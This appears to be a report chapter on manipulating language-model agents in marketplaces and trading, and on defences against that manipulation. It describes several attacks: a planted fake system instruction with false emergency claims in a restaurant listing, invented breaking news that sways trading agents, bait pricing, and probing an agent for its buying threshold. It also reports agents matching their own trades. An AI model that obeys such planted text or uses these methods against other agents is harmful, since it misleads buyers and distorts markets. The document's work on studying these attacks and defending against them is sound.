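Timber Hill's program always changed its prices by the same amount after a trade. Language-model agents are less regular, but some of their habits are strong enough to exploit.

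Agents in Microsoft's marketplace chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when it hired contractors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every false claim, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

An agent that accepts the first offer loses money only if a later one is better, but it can't check that without waiting. A seller can exploit this without lying, just by replying faster than its competitors. Suppose three restaurants would charge $12, $10 and $10 for the same meal, and the most expensive one always replies first. An agent that chose at random would overpay by 67 cents on average. One that chose the first offer 60% of the time would overpay by $1.20 on average, and one that always chose it would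 overpay by $2.

Another habit is reacting to low prices without considering how the seller makes money. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a market where only the seller knows what the buyer needs, as when a mechanic examines a car. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) controlled four buyers and four sellers in each market.

A buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 units and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 units and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 units to the buyer. A buyer who chose not to trade received 1.6 units.

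In one version, sellers had to charge the listed price of the treatment they provided. Sellers with no stated goal asked on average 4 units for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. At those prices they made 2 units on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to give everyone the cheap one. If they did, a buyer could expect to gain 1 unit (half of 10 units, minus the price of 4), which is less than the 1.6 for staying away, but all the buyers still came.

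Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets in which sellers could charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. In the markets where the researchers told sellers to maximise their own income, the sellers almost always planned to do this. Nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round on, once prices had fallen. Even when buyers could recognise a seller who had cheated them, the four together earned only 55 units on average, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying away.

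Recognising the sellers had no consistent effect on earnings. These buyers earned more, 160 units, when they could not tell the sellers apart. With sellers who had no stated goal, recognition raised the buyers' earnings from 103 units to 184. Buyers in both settings seemed to look mainly at the price, so a seller could rely on a low price to attract them.

Selling agents may be predictable too. In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, five firms sold the same product, which cost them $1 a unit, to customers who each compared three prices. The firms undercut each other so severely that 87% of those using Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those using GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. None of the firms using Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

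Karten and colleagues studied competition between real sellers, but their result suggests that a buyer could bait sellers with a fake competitor. The buyer would advertise a price it did not intend to honour, then buy from the real sellers after they lowered their prices. This would combine baiting with false supply, and an advertisement that the buyer can withdraw costs as little as a free booking.

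Someone planning such a scheme must first learn how the agent responds to prices. Lopez-Lira tested simulated traders by varying a share's price from 0.1 to 3.5 times its true value while keeping everything else the same. Agents told to invest for value tended to buy below the true value and sell above it, and their decisions changed at clear points. A baiter could use the same method to find the price at which an agent starts to buy.

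### Instructions and false news

Prompt injection, which has no counterpart on an exchange, worked on some models in experiments and not on others.

In Microsoft's marketplace, one restaurant's description included a false end-of-description marker, followed by a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant. A stronger version announced an emergency and claimed that health officials had closed one competitor and that the FBI was investigating the others. Buyers using GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B often sent all payments to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger one. The stronger attack combined an instruction with false information, so obedience alone does not explain its success.

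Similar attacks have worked on commercial systems. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which specially written web pages made search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers used the technique, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

False information may work better than false instructions against trading agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested a simple trading agent running on GPT-4o mini (July 2024) in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Prompt injection changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, compared with 62% for invented information. Two invented news items of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Removing either the named source or the word "BREAKING" from an item that had always worked made it fail every time, although its claim was the same.

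A better model was only a partial defence. GPT-4o completely resisted some of the other attacks, but false reports of events still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. In some tests, the agent's planned action mattered more than the model. A panel of false technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was about to do nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy.

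These success rates count any change in the agent's action or in the number of shares, including changes that would not have helped the attacker. The researchers also put the false items directly into the agent's information, whereas a real attacker would first need to get a post into the sources the agent reads.

The results may differ from Microsoft's because the tasks differ. An instruction to choose a certain restaurant fits the job of choosing a restaurant, while an instruction to ignore a trading strategy conflicts with a trading agent's job. A report that a chief executive has been arrested, however, is the kind of information a trading agent is supposed to act on.

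Unlike prompt injection, false news has a clear precedent. In 2013, a false report of an attack on the White House wiped an estimated $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500 share index within three minutes. The hackers who posted it had to take over a trusted news agency's account, while the attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* needs only an ordinary public account.

Trading also makes it easy to profit from a successful deception. Someone who expects false news to make agents sell a stock can bet against it beforehand and collect the gain from the market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) adds that an order settles before any person can review it. By contrast, a shop that deceives a buying agent usually has to deliver something, which the customer may be able to return.

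The harm can go beyond one bad trade. In tests on past market data, *TradeTrap* (2025) found that agents given false news or compromised data tools traded more often, put too much of their money into a few holdings and suffered severe losses.

### Motives, speed and shared models

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can consider why someone would want to buy 300 lots at $9.98, and doing so is sometimes useful. In the market that Ng and Shen studied, for example, honest agents dismissed general accusations against their partners after checking the public record of trades.

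The attackers then got around this by mentioning a trade that had really happened and adding that the partner was secretly giving someone else better terms. The agents could verify the trade but not the motive. A spoofer's order is similar, because its price and quantity are accurate and only the implied intention to trade is false. The buyers in Erlei and Meub's study had an easier problem, since they knew the sellers' costs and could have worked out who had a reason to cheat, but they mostly failed to do so. Being able to reason about motives helps an agent only if it does so and has the relevant facts.

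Being slow protects agents less in a marketplace than on an exchange, because bookings, reviews and listings often stay visible for days. A hotel owner's friends can book rooms and cancel the day before arrival, so even a slow agent will have seen the false demand.

The most important difference may be that many agents share a model. Larsen and Veiby found a weakness in one firm's program, but Robinhood's millions of customers can all use agents built on models from two companies. If 10,000 agents using the same model read a false report and it changes the decisions of 60% of them, about 6,000 will act on it, perhaps within minutes of each other. Differences in the agents' instructions and holdings would reduce that number, as the results with false indicators suggest.

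A shared model also lets attackers practise in private. Larsen and Veiby could learn about Timber Hill's program only by trading with it, at some risk and in full view of the exchange. Anyone can pay for access to a popular model and try thousands of messages on it before approaching a real agent. For example, Buecheler and colleagues tested nine sales claims on GPT-4o, picked the best and tried it again in new trials. It offset a price increase 13.3 percentage points larger than the nine claims did on average. An attacker would still not know a real agent's private instructions, which could change its response.

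Using several models in one market might limit the damage, but not reliably. Ouyang and Sui found that traders typically mispriced the 14-unit share by about 10 units when GPT-4o mini controlled them all, and priced it almost exactly right when DeepSeek-V3 did. Errors in a market split equally between the two models were much smaller than with GPT-4o mini alone. In some other combinations, prices were about as wrong as if the worse model had controlled every trader.

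Tricks may also stop working when a developer updates a model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that shopping agents behaved differently between model versions from the same company. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) typically mispriced the share by almost 11 units, while Llama 3.3 70B, released five months later, mispriced it by about 0.2. An update can also give every agent that uses the model the same new weakness at once.

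## Defences for agents, their operators and their marketplaces

### How two trading firms responded

A civil case against Igor Oystacher, who traded futures by hand at his Chicago firm, 3Red Trading, provides some of the clearest evidence of what false orders cost their victims. The CFTC accused him of placing large orders, cancelling them within a second and, as he cancelled, trading in the opposite direction with people who had added their own orders at the same price. At a hearing in April 2016, two victims explained how they had tried to protect themselves, and Judge St. Eve summarised their evidence that July in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*.

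Citadel was one of the five largest traders of E-mini futures, and its algorithms relied partly on the balance between buy and sell orders. When its profits fell in 2013, Richard May, who managed the algorithms, cut its trading in that market by more than half. May estimated that losses and missed trades cost Citadel six figures a day or more. Profits fell again in 2015, and Citadel reduced its activity by 15%. May estimated a similar daily cost over about 50 days, which would total $5 million at $100,000 a day.

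Matthew Wasko ran futures trading for a market-making group backed by HTG Capital Partners, the firm that later sued spoofers it could not name. In response to spoofing, his group offered less at the best price and sometimes switched its algorithms off. It lost about $100,000 over two years, not counting the trades it missed. The group's attempts to cancel its orders nearly always came too late, because the spoofers' opposing order arrived two to eight milliseconds after they cancelled the false ones.

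These figures come from people who had complained to the CFTC, and Wasko stood to receive a whistleblower's reward. The figures also don't separate the damage done by the false orders from the cost of retreating. But the retreat was clearly expensive, because for months Citadel did less than half its normal share of trading and so gave up profitable trades with honest traders too.

St. Eve denied the CFTC's request for an injunction but placed some restrictions on Oystacher's trading. That December he and 3Red accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a court order finding that they had spoofed, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016).

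A market maker can also stay in the market and widen its quotes. In the small example order book, quoting $9.99 and $10.03 instead of $10.00 and $10.02 doubles its margin to four cents a share, so it can absorb larger losses. But it will earn less overall if it loses more than half its trades to competitors. If every market maker widens its quotes this way, an investor who buys 1,000 shares pays $10 more.

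Another option is to ignore the orders most likely to be false:

- **Distant orders.** Fabre and Challet cite a 2013 study in which spoofers placed their orders deep in the book. Ignoring that part of the book would have helped against Sarao, but Oystacher's orders were at or near the best price.
- **Young orders.** Ignoring every order for its first second would have removed nearly all of Coscia's large orders in London and about a third of other fast traders' large orders. Across all orders the loss could be greater. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), cite research that put the median life of a Nasdaq limit order at less than a second.
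- **Unusually large orders.** In the trades the CFTC singled out, Oystacher's false orders averaged 10 to 19 times the quantity already waiting at those prices. A program could count no more than 50 lots at any one price. In the example book, the false order for 300 lots would then raise the imbalance from 0 to only 0.05 instead of 0.6. But the program would also miss a genuine large buyer, and a spoofer could spread the false quantity over several prices.

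### Weighting a signal by its cost

A shopping agent can apply the same idea by giving more weight to signals that are expensive to fake. In the hotel example, the owner of a $106 room arranged 80 free bookings to attract agents away from an equally good room at $100. The scheme worked because the agents gave every booking the same weight.

If each booking required a nonrefundable $1 deposit, the 80 false bookings would cost the owner $80. The scheme attracts guests who would otherwise have stayed at the other hotel, and each of them brings in $36 after the $70 cost of providing the room, so the owner would recover the deposits after three such sales. It would take 14 sales to guests who would have come anyway at $100, because the owner gains only the $6 overcharge on each.

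More generally, a false signal loses money when

k × c > n × g

Here k is the number of false messages, c is the cost of each message, n is the number of extra sales and g is the gain on each sale. If the bookings attract 20 guests for one night each, the owner gains $720, so the deposit would have to be more than $9 to make the scheme unprofitable. A deposit that large might put off honest travellers. It must also go to the marketplace or another party unconnected with the hotel, because otherwise the owner can return the money to the friends who made the bookings.

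An agent that cannot demand deposits can still give less weight to signals that cost little to fake, such as free bookings. Suppose it counts a free booking as one-tenth of a non-refundable one. If all the bookings in the example are free, the cheaper hotel scores −99.8 and the more expensive one −105, so the false bookings no longer change the choice. But the agent also learns less from honest free bookings and becomes biased against hotels that offer free cancellation, which many guests value.

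Trading firms do something similar when they watch completed trades as well as orders, as Citadel did. But trades can also cost little, as when Larsen and Veiby made tiny purchases from Timber Hill's program. The weight given to a signal should therefore depend on how much money the sender has committed. This weighting is arithmetic, and a language model told to discount free bookings might not do so consistently.

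### Waiting and asking for commitments

Ignoring young orders means waiting to see whether a signal lasts. Waiting a few seconds or hours wouldn't help an agent judge a hotel, because false bookings can stay in place for days. The agent should instead count only bookings that have passed the deadline for free cancellation or, better still, completed stays. It would then ignore the friends' 80 bookings. But its information would be older, and a good new hotel would have no record.

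Waiting before a purchase can also cost money. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a room will cost $20 more tomorrow. Waiting a day costs $2 on average and could save the $6 overcharge, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is being misled is above one in three. Few honest marketplaces have a risk that high. The case for waiting is stronger when the news is dramatic. An agent that paused for ten minutes after the false White House report in 2013 would have avoided selling near the bottom, because prices soon recovered. If the report had been true, the pause would have made the agent ten minutes late.

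An agent can also ask the other side for a binding commitment, since advertised prices and enquiries, unlike orders on an exchange, are often not binding. A buying agent could ask a seller to hold a price for an hour, or to guarantee in writing that a laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory. A selling agent could refuse to match a competitor's price unless the buyer could actually accept the competing offer. This would defeat the fake competitor described earlier.

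The closest test with language-model agents is the market with a neutral mediator described earlier. Mediation was the best of the eight arrangements the researchers compared, and the market kept working under their strongest attack. But the mediator enforced delivery, and the researchers did not test promises about price or quality.

Sellers will charge for commitments that expose them to risk. If there is a 5% chance that a seller's costs will rise by $20 while it holds the price, the promise costs it $1 on average. A binding quote also can't guarantee things outside the seller's control. A hotel that guarantees its own price, for example, can't guarantee that its other guests intend to keep their bookings.

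### Checking independent sources

Citadel's algorithms read the order book and also compared the prices of similar products. A second source of information protects an agent only if an attacker has to corrupt it separately. Two news sites that repeat the same social media post amount to one source. Mango Markets used prices from several exchanges, but Eisenberg bought the token on all of them.

Karten and colleagues tested cross-checking in their used-car market. They told buying agents running on Gemini 3 Flash to compare each car's price with the normal range for its claimed quality, and to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. When a dishonest seller controlled six of the twelve seller identities, these instructions cut that seller's share of revenue by about 30%. The agents bought roughly as many cars as before and went from a heavy overall loss to nearly breaking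 even.

Some fraud remained because the seller could influence most of what the buyers checked. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, but a seller could describe it as good and ask $30,000. That was within the normal range for good cars, $27,500 to $40,000, so comparing prices would not have revealed the lie. A low reputation might have revealed it, but the seller could switch to a new identity.

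An outside inspection would be harder to manipulate. A false offer would cost the buyer of that car $25,000, so a $200 inspection that always detected false offers would pay for itself if more than 0.8% of such offers were false. The same inspection would not be worth buying for a $30 dog toy, because it would cost more than the toy.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to recognise the dishonest listings. Its detection rate rose only from 88% to 92%, but the task became harder during training because the share of false identities grew.

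### Varying replies and limiting losses

Varying an agent's replies makes them harder for a baiter to predict, but this gives only limited protection. Suppose Timber Hill's program had moved its prices by a random amount between zero and one krone after each trade, instead of always by half a krone. Five tiny purchases would still have raised the price by 2.5 kroner on average, and the method would have remained profitable over many attempts. Randomness is more useful when an attacker needs an exact threshold, such as the price at which an agent starts to buy.

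In a 2021 study, Wang and colleagues let simulated traders adjust their calculated prices by random amounts, usually in the other side's favour. The traders earned more and completed more trades, and the price rise caused by false orders faded sooner, but spoofing still hurt them. Profits also rose in markets without a spoofer, so the gain probably came more from offering better prices than from being unpredictable. Manipulators can use randomness too. Oystacher had a tool that slightly changed the size of each order.

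Language models' answers already vary, yet agents in Microsoft's marketplace still favoured the first offer they received. Waiting for all the offers and shuffling them before the model reads them would help more. In the restaurant example, this would cut the average overpayment from $2 to 67 cents for an agent that always chose the first offer.

If a trick succeeds, a spending limit can contain the damage. Trading firms set similar limits on their positions, and Robinhood's agents can spend only the money in a separate account. The limit must cover a period as well as each decision, because manipulators such as Coscia take small amounts many times. A limit of $30 per purchase still lets an agent waste $600 over 20 purchases. But a tight limit blocks good purchases or sends them to the user for approval, and a user who receives too many requests may stop reading them carefully.

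Karten and colleagues tried one such limit in their market of five competing firms. They instructed some or all of the firms never to sell below cost. The bankruptcy rates below are for firms using Gemini 3 Flash when customers compared three prices.

| Firms with the instruction | Share of firms that went bankrupt |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Three of five | More than 80% |
| All five | 7% |

When customers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed with each of the three models tested, even if every firm had the minimum-price instruction. One likely reason is that a minimum price limits the loss on each sale but does not help a firm that sells too little to cover its daily costs. A model may also misapply the minimum, since it was only an instruction. A broker or card company can enforce a spending limit in ordinary software, which a seller cannot change by persuading the agent.

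### Keeping outside text apart from instructions

Trading programs are safe from prompt injection because they read only fixed fields. An operator can give a shopping agent some of the same protection by dividing its work between two models:

1. The first model reads the product page and fills in a fixed form, perhaps with the price, the memory and the delivery date. It cannot spend money.
2. The second model compares the completed forms and makes the purchase. It never sees the original page.

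The form has no field for an instruction to ignore cheaper alternatives, so such an instruction should not reach the model that chooses. It might still cause the first model to fill in the form wrongly. The form also leaves out useful details that its designer did not foresee, such as a customer's complaint about a noisy fan. In 2025, Google researchers tested a stricter version of this approach, called CaMeL. It gave strong protection on simulated office, travel and banking tasks, but completed somewhat fewer of them than an unprotected agent.

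This defence targets prompt injection and does little against false information. If the page wrongly lists 32 gigabytes of memory, the form will too. This is a serious gap for trading agents because, in the experiment described earlier, invented information changed far more of GPT-4o mini's decisions than prompt injection did.

### Changing what the market shows

The defences so far leave each agent to protect itself. An exchange or marketplace can instead change the information everyone receives, for example by hiding the best prices in the order book. In the simulations described earlier, this helped ordinary traders unless the asset's value was very volatile. If an exchange hid one level of the example book, traders would see bids from $9.99 down and offers from $10.03 up. A spoofer who wanted false orders to be visible but unlikely to trade would have to place them further from the real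 market, where they would have less influence.

Wang and colleagues (2018) found that hiding four price levels in the order book could remove so much information that far fewer traders found the book worth using. The researchers also let the spoofer search for hidden prices with small test orders. Each search usually took several attempts, sometimes more than a dozen, and some test orders traded by accident. They concluded that the effort and risk of searching outweighed the gains.

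Real exchanges would find this hard to adopt. Investors want to know the price before they trade, and US rules require share exchanges to publish their best quotes. An agent that receives only the best bid and offer would be left with no quotes. A hotel site has more freedom because it could hide the number of recent bookings, or publish only completed stays, without hiding any price.

### Minimum resting times and batch auctions

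A minimum resting time, the period an order must stay in the book before its owner can cancel it, would have made Coscia's method much riskier. In the Brent trade described earlier, a half-second minimum would have kept his large sell orders open for another 0.29 to 0.50 seconds after his purchase. Fast programs could have bought all 261 lots from him in that time, leaving him with a large unwanted position. The rule would have made little difference to Sarao, whose layers often stood for minutes.

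A rule that orders must stay open for a minimum time would also cost honest market makers money. A market maker that can't withdraw a bid for 1,000 shares can lose $50 if the price falls five cents, so market makers would have to widen their spreads. The European Parliament supported a half-second minimum in 2012, but the final EU law left it out.

Requiring hotel bookings to stay in place for a minimum time would not deter false ones, because no other customer can accept a false booking and make whoever placed it pay. A cancellation fee would work better. A minimum lifetime is useful for sellers' offers, though, because it makes them work like binding quotes.

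The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more fundamental change in 2015. Exchanges would stop continuous trading and instead hold sealed auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. All trades in an auction would take place at the single price at which supply met demand. The main aim was to end the race to be a few microseconds faster than other traders.

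Sealed auctions would also weaken spoofing. Nobody could react to the false order for 300 lots because it would be hidden until the auction. If the spoofer bid high enough to affect the auction price, the order would probably trade. But traders may want to see unfilled orders between auctions, and publishing them would give spoofers another chance to mislead people. An exchange that switched to auctions alone might also lose business to competitors that still traded continuously.

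Agent marketplaces could borrow the idea fairly easily. A site could collect restaurants' offers for one minute, then send them to the buyer's agent together in random order. No restaurant would gain by replying first, and the customer would hardly notice the delay. The agent might still favour the first offer on the list, but restaurants could no longer control whose offer that was.

### Checking an agent's own orders

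Marketplaces and brokers also need to stop the agents they admit from causing trouble. The best evidence comes from Nandi and colleagues' simulated market, where they ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents had honest tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker without holding too large a position. Some also received a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. The researchers compared sessions with and without pre-trade checks, which could reject an order before it reached the market.

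Every alert about the agents' conduct was for a self-match, in which an agent trades with its own earlier order. Even accidental self-matches can make a market look busier than it is. Without checks, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no reminder and in 2 of 30 with one. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. The checks prevented all such trades by rejecting any order that would have caused one.

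The checks also got in the way of legitimate trading. A market maker needs to both buy and sell, and the amount Sonnet traded on both sides fell by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on the number of prices it could quote at once, while only 16 would have been self-matches. A marketplace could have prevented the self-matches with much less disruption to legitimate trading by keeping the self-match check and dropping the limit on the number of prices. The conduct reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without a clear loss of trading. Haiku traded less with the reminder and showed no clear improvement in conduct.

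The absence of alerts can be misleading. If a check stops an agent from displaying more than 20 lots, and a detector reacts only to 30 or more, the detector will never raise an alert, however the agent behaves. Nandi and colleagues therefore recommend recording the orders an agent attempted and the reasons for any rejections, as well as its completed trades.

They also tested the fixed detection rules with automated searches, which found some strategies that escaped the rules completely. A machine-learning detector caught all of these strategies, but its training data included strategies of the same general type. It also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market-making program. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design trading that would evade the rules, it refused in all 240 rounds. That is encouraging, but they tested only one model with one wording of the request,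 and an ordinary search program can find such strategies without a language model.

A stricter check may harm honest traders more than it harms manipulators. Limiting each trader to twice the normal quantity at the best price barely affected three of the five legitimate programs tested. Halving that limit almost shut out two market makers. One program filling a customer's order in stages completed 20 percentage points less of it.

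An operator can also discourage manipulation while training an agent. Byrd used a detector that examined a program's last 20 actions and gave a score, Θ, from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing). The program's reward for a profitable sale was then

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as only $100. The program's victims continued to lose money, which suggests that it learned to avoid behaviour the detector recognised without fully avoiding harm.

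A simple pre-trade check for a hotel site would limit each verified person to three free bookings at a time. The hotel owner would then need 27 verified people to make 80 false bookings. But the limit would also stop an honest agent from reserving rooms at five hotels while its user decides. The site could allow extra bookings with a deposit on each, which would cost an honest user little but a dishonest hotel owner many times more.

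### How good the evidence is

| Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cross-checking price, reputation and experience | Tested on one language model; reduced fraud but did not stop it |
| Never selling below cost | Tested on three language models; failed when customers compared many prices |
| Pre-trade checks | Tested on two language models; stopped self-matches but also blocked legitimate orders |
| Keeping outside text apart from instructions | Tested on language-model agents, but not in a competitive market |
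| Ignoring parts of the order book, randomising prices, hiding prices | Tested on simpler simulated traders |
| Weighting signals by cost, waiting, binding quotes, resting times, batch auctions | For agent markets, mainly argument and calculation |

Even the tests on language models provide little evidence of how well these defences protect an agent from deception. Nobody tried to deceive the Claude models in the study by Nandi and colleagues, so it measured how well the checks restrained an agent rather than how well they protected it. The used-car experiment included a dishonest seller, but it tested the new instructions on only one of the three models, in a few runs.

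Until there is better evidence, operators have good reason to start with defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. A spending limit enforced in software works even if the agent accepts a false signal as true. A deposit makes false bookings more expensive whichever model the agent uses. Instructions to be sceptical are easy to add and worth including, but their effect may change with the next version of the model.
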